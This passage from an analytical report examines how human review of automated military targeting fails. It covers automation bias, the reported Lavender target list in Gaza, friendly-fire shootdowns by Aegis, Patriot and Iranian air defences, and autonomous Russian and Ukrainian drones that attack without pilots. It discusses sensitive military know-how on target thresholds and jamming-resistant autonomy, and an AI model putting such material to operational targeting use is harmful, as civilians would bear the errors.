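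A heavy workload may make people defer more to automation. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, found that aviators complied with automation more when their mental workload was higher, although their task was not targeting. It also found that aviators' stated trust was not enough to predict how they used the automation. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, no participant who had a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. USAARL's finding about stated trust makes that less reassuring, because people may defer to a machine more than they realise.

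### The Lavender list

The best-known allegation of hurried approval concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Sharing a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones, for example, could raise a person's score. At its peak, the officers said, the system had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

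According to the report, the army checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war and found that about 90 per cent were linked to Hamas. It then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the evidence for each person. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm the person was a man. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

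A check on the target's sex would catch very few of the errors the officers described, because many of the people misidentified would be men. The officers said the system could mistake police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name for militants.

The reported 10 per cent error rate is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked. If 10 per cent of 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The false alarm rate, which is the share of all non-targets who were wrongly marked, would be under 0.2 per cent in a population of about 2.2 million. A system with a low false alarm rate could therefore still put thousands of people in danger by mistake.

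The officers also said that the number of names depended on the score the army required. One described constant pressure to produce more targets, and said that on days when too few people scored high enough, the army attacked people with lower scores.

If the bar for listing someone were lowered, the 10 per cent error rate would no longer apply, because the evidence for the added names would be weaker. Suppose a list of 30,000 names has an error rate of 10 per cent, and a lower bar adds 7,000 names, of which 40 per cent are wrong. The error rate for the whole list rises only to about 16 per cent, but the number of people wrongly on it nearly doubles, from 3,000 to 5,800. An officer who checks only whether each target is a man would approve most of the people wrongly listed.

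Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of the law and the military's own rules.

Later evidence has cast doubt on the 20-second figure. Kahn and colleagues cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation and conclude that the early reports of approvals in seconds were likely incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders would accept. This conclusion disputes the reported speed but is compatible with the claim that people lowered the standard of evidence. If commanders accepted weaker evidence, longer reviews would not have raised that standard.

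Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, writes that the Israeli military told journalists it had not thoroughly vetted Lavender's lists. That account came from unnamed officers, and the military itself disputed it. Logs of how long officers spent on each name and how many names they rejected could settle much of the dispute, but they are not public.

If the officers' account is entirely true, commanders lowered a threshold to meet a demand for targets, and the human check was too weak to offset the change. Even then, the distinction between targets and non-targets did not collapse, because the army did not treat everyone in Gaza as a target.

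Other militaries also want faster approvals. Kahn and colleagues write that US Central Command reportedly used the Maven system in the 2026 war against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that targeting errors occurred in that war but does not establish whether hurried approval caused any of them. Laurent Gisel, a lawyer at the ICRC, told Gault that people are more inclined to trust a system when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry, as soldiers usually are.

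### What human approval can add

A human check reduces the proportion of wrong targets only if the reviewer rejects wrong recommendations at a higher rate than right ones. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who rejects half of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones approves 905 targets, of which about 5.5 per cent are wrong. A reviewer who rejects 5 per cent of each turns down 50 recommendations and may appear careful, but 10 per cent of the approved targets are wrong, the same proportion as without a check.

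Some reviewers may add nothing to the software they check. In the picture-search experiment by Deza and colleagues, people who had the software's help outperformed it only if they were better than it at finding armed individuals on their own. If an army assigns its least experienced staff to check its best software, they are unlikely to catch many errors.

More reliable software can also make reviewers less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct recommendations in a row may barely check the next one.

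Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The group argues that an operator without a few seconds to think can end up approving targets without evaluating them. Commanders could obtain waivers, and the rule would exclude defensive systems that have to react immediately.

Five seconds would be better than one, but the experiments suggest that it would often not be enough. Horowitz and Kahn's participants had at least seven seconds to examine each aircraft, and Holbrook and colleagues set no time limit on the decision, yet many people in both experiments followed wrong advice. A minimum time helps if the reviewer can use it to examine new information, such as footage from a second camera or a record of who lives in the building.

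Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only when they ask for it. Such measures reduced excessive trust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But in Holbrook and colleagues' own experiment, participants had already answered when the robot disagreed, and most still changed their answer. Answering first may help little if people cannot recheck the evidence.

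Better displays have helped in some laboratory tests. In an experiment that Bryant summarises, a marker that faded as the combat identification aid became less reliable raised participants' sensitivity. Showing the aid's reliability together with its identification, instead of in a separate part of the display, also led people to rely on the aid more appropriately. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice (2025)* also reports a benefit from making an aid more transparent, but none from giving people feedback on how well their trust matched its performance.

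This kind of display works only if the system can detect when its output is unreliable. An aid as overconfident as the US Air Force's experimental target recogniser would put a bright marker on a wrong identification.

Training can also reduce some errors. The Association for Psychological Science's *Firearm Shooting Errors Could Be Reduced Through Cognitive Training* describes research in which practice at holding back a response reduced shootings of unarmed civilians in simulations. *Examining cognition in action* reports that laboratory tests of attention predicted performance on combat-relevant tasks, so armies might also identify the people who most need such practice. This training could help a soldier who recognises a friend and fires anyway, but it would not help an officer who has no way to tell whether a name on a list belongs to a militant or the militant's cousin.

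A military could test its reviewers by mixing known errors into the recommendations they receive and counting how many of those errors they reject. The test would have to run at the pace of a real operation, with tired staff and commanders asking for more targets, because a reviewer who catches most errors on a quiet morning may catch very few at the end of a night shift.

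## Air defence crews that shot down friendly and civilian aircraft

Air defence crews work at the pace such a test would need to copy. Their radar tracks aircraft and missiles, a computer helps classify each one, and the crew may have a minute to decide whether to fire. Cases in which crews shot down the wrong aircraft are unusually well documented, because investigators can often reconstruct what the screens showed and what the crew believed.

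Crews recognise their own side using an electronic system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A ship or ground station sends a coded signal to an aircraft, and the aircraft's transponder sends a coded reply. The system has several modes, including the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. Like the rifle-mounted aid described earlier, IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly but cannot prove that it is hostile.

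### Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, the crew decided to fire four minutes after the airliner appeared on the radar screen.

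The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks and classifies aircraft, had accurate data showing that the airliner was climbing. The crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. The official inquiries mainly blamed human error, including the effects of stress. They also cited "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect a particular event ignore or misread evidence that doesn't fit it.

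Later analysts put more of the blame on the display. It did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this. The computer may also have moved the airliner's track number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier, so anyone who asked for an update on the old number would have seen a plane that really was descending. A simpler possibility is that someone mistook the airliner's shrinking distance for a shrinking altitude.

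None of these explanations requires a lowered threshold for firing, because the evidence changed on its way from the computer to the captain. A report that an aircraft was diving at the ship might have met even a strict threshold.

### A Tornado that looked like a missile

Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews' job was to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters.

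In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado jet was descending towards an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading for them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen. The crew had about one minute to decide, according to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry.

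The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Patriot battery could send Mode 4 signals but had no Mode 1 codes loaded. Part of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew radioed their headquarters through a neighbouring battery. The British board thought a better view of the surrounding airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

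The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were also very broad. They covered the many types in use around the world, and a jet coming in to land could meet them. The board wanted much tighter criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado would probably have survived if the crew had waited, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", in the board's words. Their training concentrated on recognising generic threats and included little on spotting false alarms.

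American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). They attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but found that the rules were one of the causes.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

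Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look at each target before a launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot for decades and led the army's efforts to improve its operators' vigilance after the war.

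On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so one launcher fired as soon as it was ready. When the interceptor neared the false target, it switched on its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. It shot down the aircraft, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

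Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* adds that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". Two batteries misidentified White's jet as an Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Agreement between two batteries provides little confirmation if the same interference misled both, as with two munitions running the same software.

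Official views of the crew's conduct conflicted. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that a military inquiry found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but that a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley writes that an army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, who could have aborted the missile in flight. He considers the recommendation hindsight, because the crews in both shootdowns did what the army had trained them to do.

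A third friendly fire incident happened between the two shootdowns. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it, though nobody was hurt.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It concluded that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. It also found that American air defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone".

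Its third criticism was that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, but in the 30 days of fighting Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If IFF had failed on one sortie in 1,000, about 41 friendly flights would not have replied. Even if every flight and every missile had passed a Patriot radar, about 41 of the 50 objects that did not reply would have been friendly. A crew would therefore have needed strong additional evidence before treating a missing reply as a sign of an enemy.

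The same figures give a rare estimate of how often such a system is right. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Adding the two shootdowns gives 11 engagements, of which 18 per cent were against friends. Across all 41,000 sorties, however, the system shot down only about one friendly flight in 20,000. The false alarm rate for aircraft that came near a Patriot battery was higher, because many of the flights never did, but it could have been very low and still left nearly one engagement in five aimed at a friend. A munition faces the same base-rate problem on a road where few vehicles are targets.

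Patriot engaged very few of the friendly aircraft, so its ability to tell targets from non-targets had not collapsed. The board recommended repairing IFF, sharing more information, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control over the system.

### A crew that could not supervise

Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system built in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The designers could accept a high risk of error in a nuclear war, and few friendly aircraft would be at that height. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and tracks are more ambiguous. Early studies found the automatic mode unsuitable for use against ordinary aircraft, and when the army fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised against using the mode.

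That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage every step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but crews shot none down. According to Hawley, the army came away trusting the system too much. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the problems of supervising automated air defences, and a member of the team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns later told him he had predicted everything that happened.

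After the Gulf War the army staffed Patriot crews with less experienced soldiers and gave them less training. The remaining training relied on what the army's own inquiry called "rote drills", which gave crews little practice at questioning the computer. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator who has been watching passively for hours first has to work out what is happening, which could take the whole minute.

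Hawley concludes that a poorly trained crew turns an automated weapon into "a de facto fully automated system", whatever authority the crew has on paper. He is not sure how much training would be enough, because people are very bad at monitoring such a system.

His evidence is partly personal recollection, and he had warned about the automatic mode for years, so he had a stake in being proved right. But the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry independently criticised the crews' trust in the system. He also accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm people trying to approve every shot, and supports a high level of automation for that case.

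After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, barred crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot crews launched no more missiles in that war, which ended the friendly fire. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, and Hawley considers it luck that Iraq fired no more of them. The army has since accepted that the system can be wrong and teaches crews to question its classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

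### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's air defences were on high alert in case of an American attack.

Iran's civil aviation authority blamed a series of mistakes. The crew had moved their missile vehicle and failed to realign it with north, so the directions on their display were off by 107 degrees, according to Janes. The airliner was coming from the airport, to the southeast, but appeared on the display to come from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. The operator classed it as a threat and tried to contact the coordination centre. OPSGROUP quotes the authority's finding that he fired without getting an answer, although the rules forbade firing without an order.

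FlightGlobal reports that the airliner began its take-off roll at 06:11 and that the first missile was launched shortly before 06:15, so the operator had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire. According to Rappler, he fired again 30 seconds later after seeing the target continue on its path. This was weak evidence of an attack, because an airliner whose pilots did not know what had hit it might also have continued on its path.

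The authority held that the operator could have recognised an airliner even with the wrong direction on his screen. A forensic team set up by the Canadian government accepted that misalignment was likely but found Iran's explanation incomplete. The team's report, *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, argues that the operator or his commanders should have noticed such a large error, which it puts at 105 degrees, during the six hours after the unit deployed. Iran dates the misalignment to a 100-metre move at 04:54 and puts the unit on standby until 06:07, which leaves much less time to notice the error.

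Iran's civil-military coordination centre had the flight's details and civilian radar data, but Iran has not shown whether anyone passed them to the missile unit. The Forensic Team therefore blames the whole chain of command. Iran has an interest in presenting the disaster as one operator's error, and Canada, many of whose citizens and residents were on board, was seeking to hold the Iranian state responsible. But Iran's own report acknowledges that better information existed elsewhere, so that finding does not depend on either side's motives.

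The authorities had also left the airspace over Tehran open and had not warned airlines, according to a statement by the Prime Minister of Canada. Closing it would have removed nearly all the airliners that the operator could mistake for a threat, although it would not have corrected the radar or made him more patient.

### The USS Gettysburg and its own jets

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets as they returned to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. About a minute later, the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

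Its crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the area. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly", according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). It is unclear how long the captain had to decide, but Houthi fire had left sailors with "just seconds" in earlier attacks (Fortune, 2024).

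Combat can degrade a ship's ability to recognise friendly aircraft even if no enemy weapon hits it. The information USS Gettysburg used to identify aircraft had been getting worse for weeks. Its identification friend or foe (IFF) system failed intermittently, and so did Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know IFF was not working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead also had problems.

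A crew that knows its identification friend or foe (IFF) system is down can discount an aircraft's failure to reply. The Gettysburg's crew could not do this, so a fault in their own equipment made friendly jets look more like missiles. Recognition software has a similar flaw when it reports high confidence in unreliable identifications.

The carrier group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on what others had identified as a cruise missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to TWZ, the Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report, and by then the ship had long since launched both missiles.

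Investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, but accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. The navy relieved him of command. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not challenge a mistake firmly enough. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. Business Insider adds that fatigue may have contributed.

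Navy officials told TWZ that they had found the IFF problem across the fleet, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

In March 2026, during the American war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters. All six aircrew survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the loss to Kuwaiti air defences and reports that Kuwait acknowledged it.

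The cause is much less certain. Unnamed sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible, which would make this a fighter pilot's error rather than a ground missile crew's. Without official findings on what the shooter saw and believed, the case provides little evidence about automated classification.

### Where the correct information was

| Aircraft | Time to decide | What the system showed | What the crew believed | Evidence to the contrary |
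|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | About 4 minutes | An aircraft gaining height | A fighter was descending towards them | The ship's own altitude data |
| British Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | An anti-radiation missile | A missile was about to hit them | A flight path that would soon change |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Unclear | A ballistic missile | A ballistic missile was coming | Enough to abort after launch, in an army board's disputed view |
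| Flight 752, 2020 | Under 4 minutes | A target from the wrong direction | An attack was under way | Flight details at the coordination centre |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2024 | Unclear, perhaps seconds | Aircraft labelled "unknown" | Cruise missiles were coming, and all friendly jets had landed | Friendly markings on another display |

People took part in every one of these engagements, so human involvement does not always prevent the wrong aircraft from being shot down. On the Vincennes, crew members misreported correct data. Near Tehran, according to Iran, the operator fired without the required human approval.

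These cases do not show that the crews would have done better by leaving the decision to the machine. Patriot's computer misclassified both aircraft in 2003, so removing its operators would have saved neither. An automated launcher near Tehran would have had the same misaligned radar. The Vincennes is the best case for more automation, but accurate altitude data would have helped only if the designers had programmed the system to give it enough weight.

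Both autonomy and human decisions contributed to these shootdowns. Commanders chose Patriot's automatic mode and kept it after the Tornado's loss, and engineers chose the broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles. The F/A-18 shootdown in 2003 comes closest to a failure of autonomy alone, because the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. But the tactical director's order triggered the launch, and a better understanding of the mode would have prevented it.

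In at least three of the five cases, a person or computer on the same side had information suggesting that the aircraft was not hostile, but it did not reach or persuade the person who fired. Laboratory studies of automation bias miss much of this problem because they involve one person weighing advice from one machine. A second operator looking at the same faulty screen would probably have agreed with the first, but a working link to the battalion, the coordination centre or the carrier could have supplied evidence without the same errors.

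### The engagements nobody counts

Investigators study these cases because they ended in a shootdown, so the cases can show how crews make mistakes but not how often. An error rate needs a denominator, such as the number of friendly aircraft that a crew tracked and did not fire on. The public rarely has even a rough denominator, though the Defense Science Board's count of sorties provides one.

A collection of shootdowns leaves out most of the occasions when a person or a machine prevented one. There may be no inquiry or report when an operator overrules a computer that has labelled an airliner a missile, or when a computer correctly identifies a friendly aircraft that a frightened operator wanted to shoot down. The missing cases could therefore favour either side of the argument about human control.

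It also leaves out the attacks that crews stopped. The Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times by the time of the Gettysburg's mistake, according to Marine Corps Times, which describes a chart in the investigation. A crew that held fire whenever it was unsure might have spared both jets but lost a ship to one of those attacks.

Business Insider reports that in February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American drone by mistake, and that the missiles never reached it because the ship's radar malfunctioned. A count of aircraft lost to friendly fire would leave out mistaken engagements like this one, in which the weapon failed.

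## Drones that attack whatever they find in an area

The air defence crews in those cases tried to work out what each aircraft was. Operators can skip that step by setting a weapon to treat whatever it detects in a certain area during a certain period as an enemy.

Sea mines have worked this way for well over a century. A contact mine explodes when a hull strikes it, and an influence mine reacts to a ship's magnetic field, noise or water pressure. A simple mine of either kind cannot tell a warship from a ferry, so the ferry's safety depends on where the navy laid the mines and whether it warned other ships.

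The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition dating from around 1990, does only part of the checking needed to tell targets from non-targets. It flies over an area and dives on radar transmitters whose signals match a stored list. A matching signal is good evidence of a radar, but the Harpy can't check who is standing near the radar or whether there is a hospital beside it.

Under a pure area rule, the share of a weapon's attacks that strike real targets equals the share of real targets among whatever it detects. Targets are distinguished from non-targets only before launch, when someone judges that the area holds only enemies, and that judgement becomes less reliable with time. Suppose a planner has just checked an area and found no civilians, but one enters every two hours on average. The chance that at least one enters is 8 per cent during a ten-minute flight and 39 per cent during an hour's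 search. It is practically certain over a day, and a mine can stay live for years.

### Why jamming moves the choice on board

Pilots steer many small attack drones by radio while watching video from the drone's camera, so an enemy can stop an attack by jamming the link with radio noise. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who spent six months in a Ukrainian drone team, called standard drones "highly susceptible" to jamming, according to Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026). Pilots have also become prime targets, Kramer (2026) reported for the New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. An army that loses pilots faster than it can train them has a strong reason to want drones that can attack without a pilot.

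Engineers can replace the radio link with a fibre-optic cable, but the cable adds weight and limits how long the drone can fly. They can also let an operator choose the target and have software finish the attack. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes how this works on the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood. Once the operator has locked on to a target, the software follows a moving shape that contrasts with its background. The software does not identify the shape as a tank or a tractor, but the operator has already made that judgement.

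The autonomous version of the Molniya has no operator during the attack, so no one can call off the attack if a bus pulls in. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) explains that the drone carries a camera and a computer but no control antenna, so it has no link to jam and no signal to detect.

An army might accept more wrong attacks in order to hit more targets, as an invented example shows. Suppose jamming stops 70 of every 100 piloted drones, and the pilots of the other 30 choose correctly 90 per cent of the time. They attack 27 real targets and 3 false ones. If 90 of 100 autonomous drones arrive but identify targets correctly only 60 per cent of the time, they attack 54 real targets, twice as many as the piloted drones, and 36 false ones, twelve times as many.

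Wasted drones are easier to accept when they are cheap. CSIS reports that the Molniya initially cost about $300, compared with about $50,000 for the Lancet, a more sophisticated Russian munition. In September 2025 Russia launched about 2,200 of the twin-engined Molniya-2 and about 400 Lancets.

A drone that has lost its link to jamming could still compare each object it finds with a target profile, then crash in an empty field if nothing matched, so jamming does not explain why it should stop classifying objects. But a rule to attack anything in an area is easier to build, because it needs no labelled pictures of the enemy's vehicles and the camera only has to detect that something is there.

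### The 2024 test near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, that a Ukrainian military unit had tested ten quadcopters two years earlier at the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. He said the drones flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets (dev.ua, *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*).

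The drones had no video link, so nobody could watch what they did next. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Operators later inspected the area with piloted drones and found that the ten AI-controlled drones had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Almost all of this account comes from Kokhanovskyy, who was not at the test, according to Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*. Ukraine's government has not confirmed it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), and military officials did not answer New Scientist's questions. Kokhanovskyy also makes drones, so a story about how deadly they are could help his business. But the account is plausible, because he gave it at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian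 embassy and it describes something that Ukraine's stated rules forbid, which would be an awkward thing to invent.

The claimed result is also too vague to give a hit rate or a false alarm rate. Ten drones hit perhaps three targets, and the accounts omit what happened to the rest. Several may have struck the same truck, and others may have crashed or found nothing. The later flights could show who was dead, but not whether one of the soldiers had tried to surrender just before the attack.

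The drone cannot have attacked literally "everything," which would include trees, so its model presumably looked for people and vehicles. Kokhanovskyy's description mentions no check of whose side they were on or whether they were still fighting. Whoever set up the test treated their presence in the area as proof that they were enemies who were still fighting. This is collapse in the sense used here, and it resulted from a decision made before launch.

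Kokhanovskyy says the test was never repeated on a larger scale and blames Ukraine's restrictions. An academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded instead that the attack must have shown that keeping people in the loop works better militarily. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which explanation is right.

An earlier attack of this kind may have taken place in Libya in 2020. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces there had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters, and it described the drones as able to attack without a data link. The panel did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets or killed anyone while operating without one.

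### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. It failed to get round a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Kramer writes that Bubynets was running away.

Ukrainian officials and drone experts told Kramer that people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, but its software chose the exact target once the drone got close. They think the software was searching for propane tanks.

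| Claim | Evidence | How certain it is |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian drone killed three civilians | Named victims and a known place and date | Well established |
| It had no pilot | No antenna on the drones, and no radio signals from the group of about six | Strong, but mostly from Ukrainian officials |
| It carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run recognition software | Reporters photographed the module in two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model | Confirmed for those two, and likely for this one |
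| Its software could recognise propane tanks | Officials say they read the unencrypted code | Depends on the officials' description |
| It was heading for the tanks | The code and the programmed destination | Probable |

*A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (Meduza, 2026) notes that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. The module alone would not prove autonomy either, since a drone could use the same computer only to steer the last few hundred metres after a pilot had picked the target. A missing antenna is better evidence, although a drone that is on a fibre-optic cable or flies to set coordinates doesn't need one. The recognition code is the most important part of the officials' account because it distinguishes this drone from one that only flies to set coordinates.

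If the account is right, the software was looking for a type of object and did not mistake Bubynets for a soldier. Nothing in the public descriptions of its code suggests that it checked for people nearby. In the table of four outcomes, finding a propane tank would have counted as a hit. Even with a perfect d' for tanks and other objects, the three would have been in just as much danger. A drone that flew better might have put them in more danger, because it could have reached the tanks and set off a larger explosion.

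Kramer lists "person" among the categories that developers train such systems to recognise, so a drone could in principle have turned away when it detected someone. But an open petrol station usually has customers, so a working check for people would have stopped most attacks on one. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. By that account, people made the most serious decision, to attack civilian objects, before the drones took off.

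The crash into the wall was a separate navigation failure. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone had been "trained in virtual reality" to track specific objects. Training on simulated scenes can lead to the kind of distribution shift that made Maven perform worse in snow, although nobody has shown that this caused the crash.

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS more cautiously called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Even that claim depends on the standard of documentation, because CSIS had already linked an earlier Russian drone to civilian casualties.

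### Russia's V2U

That earlier drone is the V2U, a loitering munition with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that it can search for and select targets by itself. It can navigate by comparing its camera footage with images stored on board, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

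According to CSIS, V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems, which an operator could have used to communicate with them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties.

In the most alarming report, CSIS says seven V2Us left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled above them and then attacked. If the software did this alone, it comes close to following a rule to attack whatever is found in an area, because any gathering along the way could become a target. But the attack happened before modems disappeared from the V2Us, so an operator may have redirected the drones. CSIS infers autonomy partly from how the drones behaved, and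 seven pilots or one pilot with a map could produce similar behaviour.

It is also unclear what the V2U can recognise. CSIS reports that the drone runs YOLOv5, a publicly available object detector, and that it finds vehicles, infrastructure and people by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". The two statements are hard to reconcile because YOLOv5 normally labels each object it finds as, for example, a "car" or "person".

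Other reports offer weaker evidence. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an AI-written summary of Ukrainian news articles, mentions attacks on groups of people, including at a market, but gives no details that would show who or what chose the targets. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says the hardware could support autonomous attacks, but that there is probably "a lot of nuance" in the claim that it does. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare* (2026) reports that V2Us attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. Those attacks came two months before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia and suggest that Russia had been trying the same kind of target with more than one drone.

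### Ukraine's policy and known use by December 2026

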